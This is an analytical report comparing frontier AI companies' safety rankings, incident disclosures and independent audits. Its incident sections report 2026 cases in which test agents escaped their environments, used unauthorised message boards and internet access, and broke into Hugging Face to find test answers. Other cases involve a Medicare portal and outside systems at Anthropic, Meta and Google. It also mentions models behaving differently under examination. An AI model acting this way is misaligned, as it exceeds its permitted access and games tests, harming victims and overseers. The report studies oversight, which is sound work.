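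The overall ceiling differs between versions of the paper and even within the spring 2026 copy, where it is 54 per cent in the executive summary and 51 in the results section. The whole difference comes from risk analysis, for which the summary gives a ceiling of 39 per cent and the results section 28. The higher figure is more plausible. OpenAI by itself scored 28 per cent on risk analysis, so the lower figure could be right only if no other company beat OpenAI on any criterion in that dimension, which is unlikely because Meta was just one point behind.

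The scores on individual criteria are more informative than the totals. No company scored above 10 per cent for having a process to discover kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed. All twelve scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk they will accept. Seven scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75 per cent for its Responsible Scaling Officer.

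Anthropic's score of 34 per cent means that its policy contains, after weighting, about a third of what SaferAI would expect from a mature, dangerous industry. It does not measure the share of risks that Anthropic manages, because the researchers checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process would work. A company that sets a capability threshold far too high can still score well for having one.

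Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, not the complete rewrite of February 2026. G42's third place calls for caution because SaferAI, which scored the companies, helped G42 write its framework. SaferAI discloses this and publishes a quotation and its reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether it scored G42 too generously.

### The AI Safety Index

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators and sent it to seven experts, who gave each company a letter grade in each domain they covered. The six domains are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The Institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, averaged them within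 each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

The table compares the overall scores with those from the two editions of 2025.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 (C+) | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 (C) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 (C) | Yes |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 (D+) | Yes |
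| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 (D-) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 (D-) | No |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 (F) | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 (F) | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | No |

The numerical scores are a better guide than the letter grades. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in the scorecard because a 0.03-point drop put it below the 2.3 cutoff for a C+. Elsewhere in the same report, the Institute still gives OpenAI a C+. The Institute describes the Index as biannual, so readers may want to check for a newer edition before quoting these grades.

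No company got more than a D+ in existential safety, the weakest domain. The panel most strongly criticized broken or weakened promises. The Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if they approached a dangerous threshold. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

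Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ in the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to a B- in July 2026, even though its promise to pause had become weaker. Reviewers credited Anthropic for detailed thresholds, a named officer and outside reviews of its Risk Reports, which apparently outweighed the weaker promise. The experts choose their own weights, so a reader who cares mostly about that promise could reasonably conclude that the grade should have fallen.

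DeepSeek's score changed the most. It was 0.37 points in the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had almost tripled five months later, and then fell by more than half by July 2026. The 2026 edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, but these can't fully explain the drop, because both belong to the current harms domain and DeepSeek's grades fell in four domains. The panel also gained a member, which may have affected the grades.

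DeepSeek publishes so little that its grade depends heavily on how reviewers treat missing evidence. On governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers. If a few reviewers weighed missing evidence differently, DeepSeek's grade could change even if the company did nothing.

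### Survey answers

The Institute emailed a 35-question survey to all nine companies in April 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. The five that responded hold the top five places.

Answering the survey helps a company because participation is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and because the answers give reviewers evidence they could not get elsewhere. Sixteen of the questions are about whistleblowing, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta could earn some credit by describing theirs in the survey, but a company that did not respond might get no credit for an equally good policy.

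Z.ai answered the survey and scored 0.88, while Alibaba did not answer and scored 0.87, so responding could easily have determined which company came fifth. It cannot account for the larger gaps, such as the one between Meta and xAI. xAI's score fell by almost half in the edition for which it did not answer, but reviewers also criticised it over reports that Grok had generated sexual images of children, and for having no evident safety team. Companies with better practices may also be more willing to answer questions about them.

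### Chinese regulation

Chinese companies must register their algorithms, carry out security assessments before deployment and label AI-generated content. They make fewer voluntary commitments than American companies, and the Future of Life Institute thinks existing legal requirements may be part of the reason. An index based on voluntary policies can therefore miss practices that are compulsory in China.

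To reduce this problem, the Institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese laws, standards and drafts for each domain. Some of these rules are hard to classify as voluntary or binding. China's standard on the security of generative AI services is officially a recommendation, but it contains the method that companies use for their compulsory security assessments. A company that ignored it could have trouble showing that it had met the binding rules.

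The summary may also raise scores. The Institute writes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect the regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership. Giving credit for a legal duty makes more sense when measuring how well the public is protected than when measuring how much a company does voluntarily. Either way, reviewers still need evidence that the company complied with the law.

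Regulation cannot explain why the three Chinese companies differ, since the same national laws apply to all of them. But the choice of indicators may disadvantage all three. Half of the information-sharing indicators concern HAIP reports, the EU code, the Seoul commitments, the Institute's own survey, and a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Four of these five come from Western institutions or from international processes in which American companies have participated much more than Chinese ones.

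### Where the rankings agree

The table shows the companies that appear in at least two of the three exercises, apart from Cohere and Nvidia.

| Company | White House study | Framework evaluation | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google | 76.7% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 18% | Not graded |
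| Amazon | 66.7% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not scored | 16% | 0.65 |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in all three columns. Four companies appear in every column, which gives six pairs to compare. The White House study and the Index rank five of the six pairs in the same order and differ only on whether OpenAI or Anthropic comes first. The framework evaluation and the Index also rank five pairs in the same order, and differ on whether Google or Meta ranks higher.

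OpenAI's lead over Anthropic in the White House study comes from one indicator out of 30. The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, so that lead is too small to show that OpenAI did better. In the framework evaluation, Meta leads Google by one percentage point. If SaferAI had given risk treatment twice the weight of the other dimensions, Google would have led by 21.6 to 21.0. Doubling the weight of risk identification would have put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic.

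Larger differences usually come from measuring different things. SaferAI's researchers explain that Meta makes firmer commitments on modelling risks and monitoring after release, while Google's framework often uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Index also counts research, model cards and cooperation with outsiders, and Google does much better than Meta in these areas. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures only disclosure, even puts Google ahead of OpenAI.

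The three rankings do not independently confirm each other. The Future of Life Institute took the indicators for its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI and used evidence that SaferAI had collected, though its own panel did the grading. Even so, the panel graded Google's framework above Meta's, while SaferAI had rated Meta's higher. Both companies had updated their frameworks between the two assessments, so the difference may be due to the revisions as well as to different judgements.

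All three teams read many of the same company documents, so if Anthropic described a practice that did not exist, it could gain points from all three. The agreement between their scores is good evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI have published more detailed commitments and accounts of their work than most of their competitors, but weaker evidence that they are the safest companies.

### Objections to scoring

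A common objection is that scores reward paperwork. SaferAI's researchers accept that a company with good practices and a short framework could score below a company with worse practices and a longer one. They cite xAI as an example of a company not doing what it wrote, since it released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. They reply that outsiders need to know in advance what a company will do, so failing to write it down is a real shortcoming. This reply is convincing for thresholds and responsibilities, but less so for security measures, which a company may have good reason to keep secret.

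The Index relies less on documents than the other two exercises, because four of its nine indicators on current harms are benchmarks that outsiders can run on the models. Alibaba did better on these than reviewers expected, although it has no safety framework. But the Institute admits that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the scores do not certify how safely a particular model works in practice.

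A second complaint is that the reviewers have their own views. In the online summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), panel member David Krueger, founder of the organisation Evitable, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Another member, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The Institute, which chose the panel and the indicators, also campaigns on AI risks.

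Strict reviewers probably lower every company's grade but change the ranking less, so the ranking is more reliable than the claim that no company deserves better than a C+. But some indicators favour companies that share the panel's concerns. One measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, so a company will lose points if its chief executive sincerely thinks such risks are remote and says so.

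The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, which may help reviewers be frank. But outsiders then can't tell whether a C resulted from general agreement or from an A and an F. Publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain, without names, would show how much the reviewers disagreed.

Developers of open models, such as Mistral, can object that an index like this does not suit them. Once a company has released a model's weights, it can no longer filter or monitor how people use the model. It will also find it much harder to meet criteria about preventing people from training away the model's safeguards. Relatedly, Wang and colleagues recommend that governments write separate commitments for companies with different roles.

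This objection has some merit, but it explains little of Mistral's low grade. A company can publish a whistleblowing policy or a safety framework whether or not it releases weights, and Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a framework. A company that releases weights also has more reason to test carefully beforehand, because it cannot take them back. If the panel had given Mistral a C for current harms instead of an F, its overall score would have risen from 0.33 to at most 0.66, which is still an F.

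## Checking reports against incidents

A company can earn points in a ranking for an incident procedure it has never had to use. When something goes wrong, outsiders get evidence that the company does not fully control, such as a victim's account or the date a government received a warning. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached external systems without permission. Outsiders can compare these cases with what the companies had already written about incidents.

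Comparing a company's statement with an incident is fair only if the statement covered that kind of incident. A company that promised to tell customers about faults in its products has not broken that promise if it doesn't tell them that an unreleased model escaped from a test. But the promise may be too narrow to protect the people affected.

### What companies reported about incidents

The fourth theme of the 2025 OECD questionnaire includes questions on whether companies document how they deal with incidents, how they share information about them, and whether they report them publicly.

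OpenAI gave fairly detailed answers in its HAIP report. It says it keeps investigation logs, reviews significant incidents for their root causes and shares the lessons with relevant internal teams. It also says it tells partners and customers about problems directly and "occasionally" publishes an account. Elsewhere in the report, it says that "unified monitoring pipelines" track its advanced agents in real time.

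Google reported "mature incident management and crisis response capabilities" and round-the-clock monitoring of its products, services and infrastructure. It publishes some incidents on its blog and on a status page for its cloud services. Anthropic answered mostly with links to its Transparency Hub.

In their answers, none of the three companies gave a deadline for sharing information about incidents. OpenAI said it shares this information "when appropriate", so it could wait three months without contradicting its report.

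Google and Anthropic also wrote mainly about products they had already released. Google's answer on documenting incidents begins with what it does after launch, and Anthropic's links to a section called "Post-Deployment Monitoring". Those answers barely cover pre-release tests, where most of the 2026 cases happened. OpenAI's answers are easier to check against incidents because it did not limit them to released products.

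In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no published frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. It did find that OpenAI and Anthropic regularly report on people who misuse their models. Those reports show that both companies can investigate and publish, but they cover outsiders' conduct, which is less embarrassing to disclose than a company's own mistakes.

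Two companies described their emergency procedures in the Institute's survey. OpenAI wrote that it can quickly withdraw a model worldwide, and that it did so after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Z.ai claimed that it could do the same within 12 hours, had held a full live drill in the past year, and had a named incident commander and a duty roster covering every hour of the week. Z.ai's answer is more specific, but OpenAI's is easier to confirm because users could see GPT-4o change, while outsiders can't see a company's internal drill.

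### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Anthropic and Google both cite the same agreement in their answers on sharing information about incidents. The Frontier Model Forum announced it on 28 March 2025, a few weeks before the first HAIP reports. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all its member firms signed. The agreement is voluntary and covers information on

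- weaknesses in frontier models, such as jailbreaks;
- threats from people trying to gain access to the models or manipulate them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including attacking computer systems and acting autonomously.

Only member firms receive the information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members in May 2026 still included all four companies whose agents reached outside systems that year. Members may use what they learn only for specified safety and security purposes, such as improving their tests or preparing their response to a similar incident.

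In the same paper, the forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange meant to prevent harm, incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, and incident response is the work of containing the damage. The agreement covers only information sharing. When Anthropic and Google cite it in answer to a question about incidents, they disclose a channel to their competitors without saying when either company would warn a victim, a government or the public.

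The forum also argues that near-misses and early warning signs are better suited to voluntary sharing than to compulsory reports, because too many minor reports could hide the serious ones. This is reasonable, but outsiders then depend on voluntary sharing to work. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum's progress update about a year after the agreement, reports that members have shared information in the agreed categories, including collections of jailbreaks. It does not give the number of exchanges or describe any case in which a warning from one company prevented an incident at another.

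### Five cases and their dates

The table lists five cases from 2026. Blank cells are unknown.

| Case | Date of event | Company learned of it | Those affected told | Public told | First to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after earlier warning signs | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI and an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | | 10 September | | |
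| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | | | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta | | | | August | |
| Google | May | | | September | |

The time a company takes to discover an event is some evidence of how well it monitors, and the time it then takes to notify those affected reflects how it behaves once it knows. For four of the five cases, we can calculate at most the total time from event to notice from these dates, which combines the two.

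*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* (James, 2026) counts the ten days from the start of the attack. OpenAI says it took nine days, but that it contacted Hugging Face on the same day it found evidence linking its agents to the attack. By that account, nearly all the delay came from OpenAI not knowing what its agents had done.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers.

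Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It had detected the intrusion earlier that week, contained it and informed law enforcement, but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in its own systems led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July the two companies found that this activity and the intrusion were part of the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

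OpenAI staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a second sign, an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced the alert to agents using the message board, but those on call decided that the test could continue.

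On 5 July, OpenAI's security team opened an incident after an internal service failed. The team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and the tests resumed. The people leading the response did not understand the significance of the messages between agents. By 8 July, the agents had internet access and a new message board.

OpenAI's practice here differed from its HAIP report, which said that it shares lessons from incidents with relevant teams. What one team saw in May did not properly inform the response in July. However, the statement concerned "significant reported incidents", and OpenAI may not have classed the May sighting as one. If so, the failure was in deciding what counts as an incident, which a HAIP report can easily leave out.

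OpenAI's statement about monitoring agents in real time is less consistent with the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company's monitoring of models' written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding rather than research work. OpenAI had also left its usual safeguards off during the test to measure the models' full abilities. A reader of the 2025 report could reasonably have assumed that the monitoring covered the company's most capable agents wherever they ran. OpenAI may have meant only some of its agents, but it did not say so.

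Other reported practices worked as described. OpenAI had reported that it discloses software flaws to the companies responsible, and it did so here, working with the maker of the affected software to test the fixes. At least one flaw now has an entry number in a public catalogue, so the evidence of disclosure does not rest entirely on OpenAI's word. OpenAI had also written that it reviews significant incidents for root causes, and it published such a review, with a detailed timeline, 36 days after its first announcement.

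The first announcement was much less complete. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of the alert on 19 July but left out the earlier signs. The Record noted that OpenAI did not disclose what data its agents had accessed or for how long. AI executives demanded more detail, and on 24 July Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but had not given a date.

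OpenAI updated its announcement on 28 July to clarify that the unreleased model involved was a research prototype it never planned to release, and to disclose that the agents had also used four accounts on other services. In its August report, OpenAI gave the dates of the first warning signs, described the data taken and admitted that training may have reinforced the behaviour. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published their own investigation the same day.

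An assessment of OpenAI's disclosure would have been harsher in July than at the end of August, by which time the company had added many of the unflattering details missing from its early account. Early statements are often incomplete because the company is still investigating, so the fairest comparison uses both the first statement and the final one. The first shows what the company was willing to disclose before it had all the facts, and the final one shows whether it later added unflattering details.

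The company also claims that its present monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Outsiders cannot check this by rerunning the incident. The claim also assumes that staff would have acted on the alert, and they did not do so on 27 June. The more relevant change may be OpenAI's plan to define which kinds of agent behaviour staff must escalate, and who can decide to stop a test or notify those affected. Its description of the plan suggests that these responsibilities were not clear enough before.

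Official inquiries may produce more evidence. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and that attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve documents.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. The Australian government received notice on 10 September, 84 days later.

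The delay may reflect a failure to notify the government or a failure to detect the access. OpenAI may have discovered the access soon after it happened and waited most of the summer to report it, or it may have discovered it only in September and sent the notice at once, as it did with Hugging Face.

OpenAI's July statements leave unclear whether it had found the access to the Medicare portal by then. On 28 July, 40 days after the access, the company wrote that it was reviewing its models' broader activity, had found a few accounts accessed during other tests, and would continue to notify the owners of the services. It did not name the services. If the Medicare portal was among them, the government waited at least another 44 days to be notified. Otherwise, the review had not yet found an intrusion into a government health service.

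The case reveals a weakness in practice under either explanation, but it is harder to show that OpenAI broke a promise. Its 2025 report mentions direct contact with partners and customers, and the operator of a portal that an agent enters uninvited may be neither. The report also sets no deadline. If it had set one, such as the 2 to 15 days the EU code allows for reporting serious incidents to authorities, outsiders could at least have asked when that period began.

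OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the date it first learned of the access. Until then, 84 days is only the longest the company could have kept silent about it, and quoting that figure as the actual time could overstate the delay.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so the public learned of the earliest one at least three months after it took place.

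Anthropic deserves credit for publishing, because a company can easily handle an incident of this kind without telling anyone but the victims. But Anthropic's 2025 HAIP report consists mainly of links, so it contains almost nothing to check against the case. The delay suggests that Anthropic was slow either to notice the incident or to publish it. The case is therefore evidence that Anthropic was willing to disclose, but it doesn't show how well the company detects incidents or how quickly it warns the people affected.

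Meta acknowledged in August that one of its models had hacked an outside system during testing before release. Meta filed no HAIP report in the first round, and the Future of Life Institute had found no incident reports from the company about its frontier models. There is therefore no detailed promise to compare with the incident, so the case is not evidence of a gap between promise and practice, or of a practice that worked. It does show that a company may disclose an incident even without a published framework for reporting incidents.

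Google confirmed in September that one of its agents had reached an outside system during a test in May. That delay of more than three months is long for a company that reported mature incident management and round-the-clock monitoring. But Google may have detected the problem within minutes and told the affected party the same day, in which case its monitoring worked and only the public had to wait. In its HAIP report, Google states that it has published information about incidents, not that it publishes all of them or does so quickly. Without the dates of detection and notification, this case also doesn't show whether Google's report was accurate.

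These three cases are relevant to the Frontier Model Forum agreement because all the companies involved are members. Anthropic's tests began to go wrong in April, Google's incident was in May, and OpenAI's staff saw the first signs in late May. The known dates of public disclosure all fall on or after 16 July, when Hugging Face published its own account.

If the companies knew about their incidents in the spring, they could have warned each other through the agreement, and an early warning might have led OpenAI to take the signs in May and June more seriously. If they searched their records only after the news from Hugging Face, they had nothing to share before then. Outsiders cannot tell which is true, or whether a warning went out and had no effect. In November 2025 the Institute judged that details of the agreement's use were unclear, and they are still unclear for the cases where the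 agreement would have been most useful.

### Why more disclosed incidents can be a good sign

The number of incidents a company discloses is the product of the number of tests it runs, the share of tests that go wrong, the share of those failures it notices, and the share of noticed failures it publishes. Only the share of tests that go wrong measures how well the company controls its agents, so the company that discloses the most incidents is not necessarily the least safe.

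Suppose two companies each run 10,000 tests. Ten of the first company's tests end with an agent reaching an outside system, and the company notices eight of these and publishes all eight. Thirty of the second company's tests end that way, but it notices only four and publishes two. The second company has three times as many incidents but discloses a quarter as many.

A company that improves its monitoring will probably report more incidents at first, even if its agents behave no worse. After July, OpenAI and the other developers had strong reasons to search old records for similar cases, so some of the disclosures that followed may reflect better searching. Punishing companies for each disclosure could also discourage them from looking. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties. Its members would benefit from lenient treatment,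 but the incentive it describes is real.

A company could also use this argument to excuse any number of failures. Readers can test the excuse by checking who found each incident and how soon. If monitoring has improved, the company should discover more of its incidents before the victims do, and discover them sooner. In July, Hugging Face found the intrusion at least three days before OpenAI received the alert that led to its own investigation. If OpenAI detects its next incident itself within an hour, that would be evidence of progress even though the total number of incidents had gone up.

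Incident counts also don't reflect severity, since an agent that opens one exposed account adds as much to the count as one that reaches dozens of a company's main servers. The forum warns that vague definitions lead companies to report different things, which makes their figures hard to compare. Anthropic's case could count as one incident, because Anthropic made a single disclosure, or as three, because three organisations were affected.

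For the same reasons, readers cannot use what happened at OpenAI to rank all the frontier developers. OpenAI has published far more about the Hugging Face incident than Meta or Google has about theirs, partly because the victim went public first, so OpenAI's failures are unusually visible. A developer missing from the table may have had no such incident, failed to notice one, or decided not to publish it. A company that runs few tests with tools may also have had fewer chances to fail.

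A detailed account of an incident is much better evidence about the company where it happened than about how that company compares with others. Regardless of how competitors performed, the Hugging Face case shows that OpenAI's monitoring had a serious gap in July 2026 and that a warning did not lead staff to stop the test.

The 2026 HAIP reports offer another check. OpenAI's covers the third quarter, when the Hugging Face break-in took place and the Australian government received its notice, so readers can see whether the company mentions either in its answers on incidents. Anthropic's covers the second quarter, when at least some of its tests went wrong, but the company didn't tell the public until after that quarter. If Anthropic left them out, the reporting period might explain why, and next year's report would be a fairer test.

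## Independent verification and legal duties

Outsiders need a way to check a company's report without waiting for an incident. In verification, someone other than the company checks whether a reported practice exists and works as described. How much the checker can confirm depends mainly on what they can see.

To verify a company's claim that it tests every major model before release, an outsider would have to find out whether the tests took place, if they came before the release, whether any models were skipped, and what the company counts as "major". That definition can decide whether the claim is true. OpenAI, for example, published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model a frontier model.

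### Five ways to check one claim

The weakest evidence is a document the company publishes itself, such as a HAIP report or a system card. Readers can see what the company claims, compare each card's date with the model's release date, and look for models that have no card. But the company may have tested a model without publishing a card, or may never have run a test that a card describes. The OECD checks only that a HAIP report is complete and that its links work, so filing a report adds no evidence that its claims are true.

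An outside review of the document is a stronger check, because an expert judges whether its evidence supports its conclusion. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that section and at first found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It later updated the review. Most readers would have struggled to spot such a gap. In our example, a reviewer might notice that the company had tested only an early version of a model. But a reviewer who sees only the document cannot find a model that the company left out of it.

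Outsiders can also test a company's model. METR did this with Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, according to METR's list of publications. If the tester publishes the date and results, readers know that at least one test of that model took place before release. They learn nothing from it about the company's own tests or about models the company never gave to outsiders.

External testing is easier to verify when the company names the testers. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. In another answer to the same survey, the testers' names were withheld, so outsiders cannot ask them when the test took place.

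A reviewer with access to internal records and staff can check a developer's claim that it tests every model before release. They can ask for a list of all the models released in the past year, pick several, and compare the test logs with the release approvals. They can also ask staff whether anyone cut a test short. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* also drew on material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the public version of a report.

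Even this depends on whether the company hands over everything. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, so findings based on the planned two days would have relied on an incomplete record.

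A continuing audit provides the strongest evidence. The auditor follows models through training and release, so they could notice that a model is about to be released untested instead of reconstructing events a year later. Continuing audits also make it harder for a company to behave well only while someone is watching. But an auditor who confirms that every test took place may still not know whether the tests would have revealed a dangerous ability.

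*Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* offers a more formal scale. AVERI, a non-profit institute founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, published the paper in January with 47 co-authors. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, from baseline transparency to "treaty-grade verification", according to the summary of a Lawfare podcast by Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026). "Treaty-grade" suggests a check strong enough for rival governments that expect each other to cheat.

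Brundage wants auditors to assess whole companies as well as individual models. The claim in our example covers every model, so no number of tests on one model can confirm it. He also discusses the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and made its cars run more cleanly during them. An AI company or its models could also behave differently when examined. A standard scale would help readers because "independently audited" could otherwise mean anything from a week with the company's documents to a year inside its offices.

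### Who examines the companies now

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Public funding makes both institutes financially independent of AI companies, but they still depend on the companies for access, and a company can end a voluntary agreement.

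METR refuses payment for its evaluations, though its *Featured Research* discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to models and tokens. METR can also compare companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents working inside these companies.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review of only some heavily redacted Risk Reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has a say over who does these reviews, which is a useful check on the company. But the reviewer's job is to assess a particular report, not to find out whether Anthropic tests every model.

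In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI went further and pledged that their companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei made his pledge on 12 September.

Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and in October it gave METR employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares four of these arrangements, using Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* for Anthropic and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* for OpenAI.

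| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with company computers, office space and internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Limited to a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
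| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, tests and results | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |

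METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to a continuing audit. METR can look at the company's practices, talk to its staff and publish without the company's permission, so it could check whether Anthropic tests every major model before release. Readers would learn the result only if METR chose to investigate this and published its report.

As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four agreements includes a check on whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will mainly help the company's researchers understand what happens inside a model. He also notes that the evaluators cannot use the company's Slack, where staff message each other, and can talk only to some employees. He concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

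They may still produce valuable results. OpenAI will share source code, training data and unreleased versions of models where an evaluation needs them, which is far more than testers get from a finished product. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions. That would come much closer to verifying the claim in our example.

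### Who may publish

Amodei wrote in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. As of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications, according to people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over full reports.

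Anthropic's redactions removed a lot from METR's November assessment, but METR was allowed to say so, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much of the argument they have to take on trust, which they could not have known if the contract had also kept the redactions secret.

An unusual restriction in Apollo's contract with OpenAI lets Apollo publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or an evaluator's misunderstanding. But suppose an employee tells Apollo that the company skipped a test, and no record of the test exists. OpenAI could decline to confirm this, and Apollo might be unable to prove it. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions.

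Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees while it was finalising its contracts, citing its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other staff more cautious in interviews, which would make the interviews less informative.

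### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the signatories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways.
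2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

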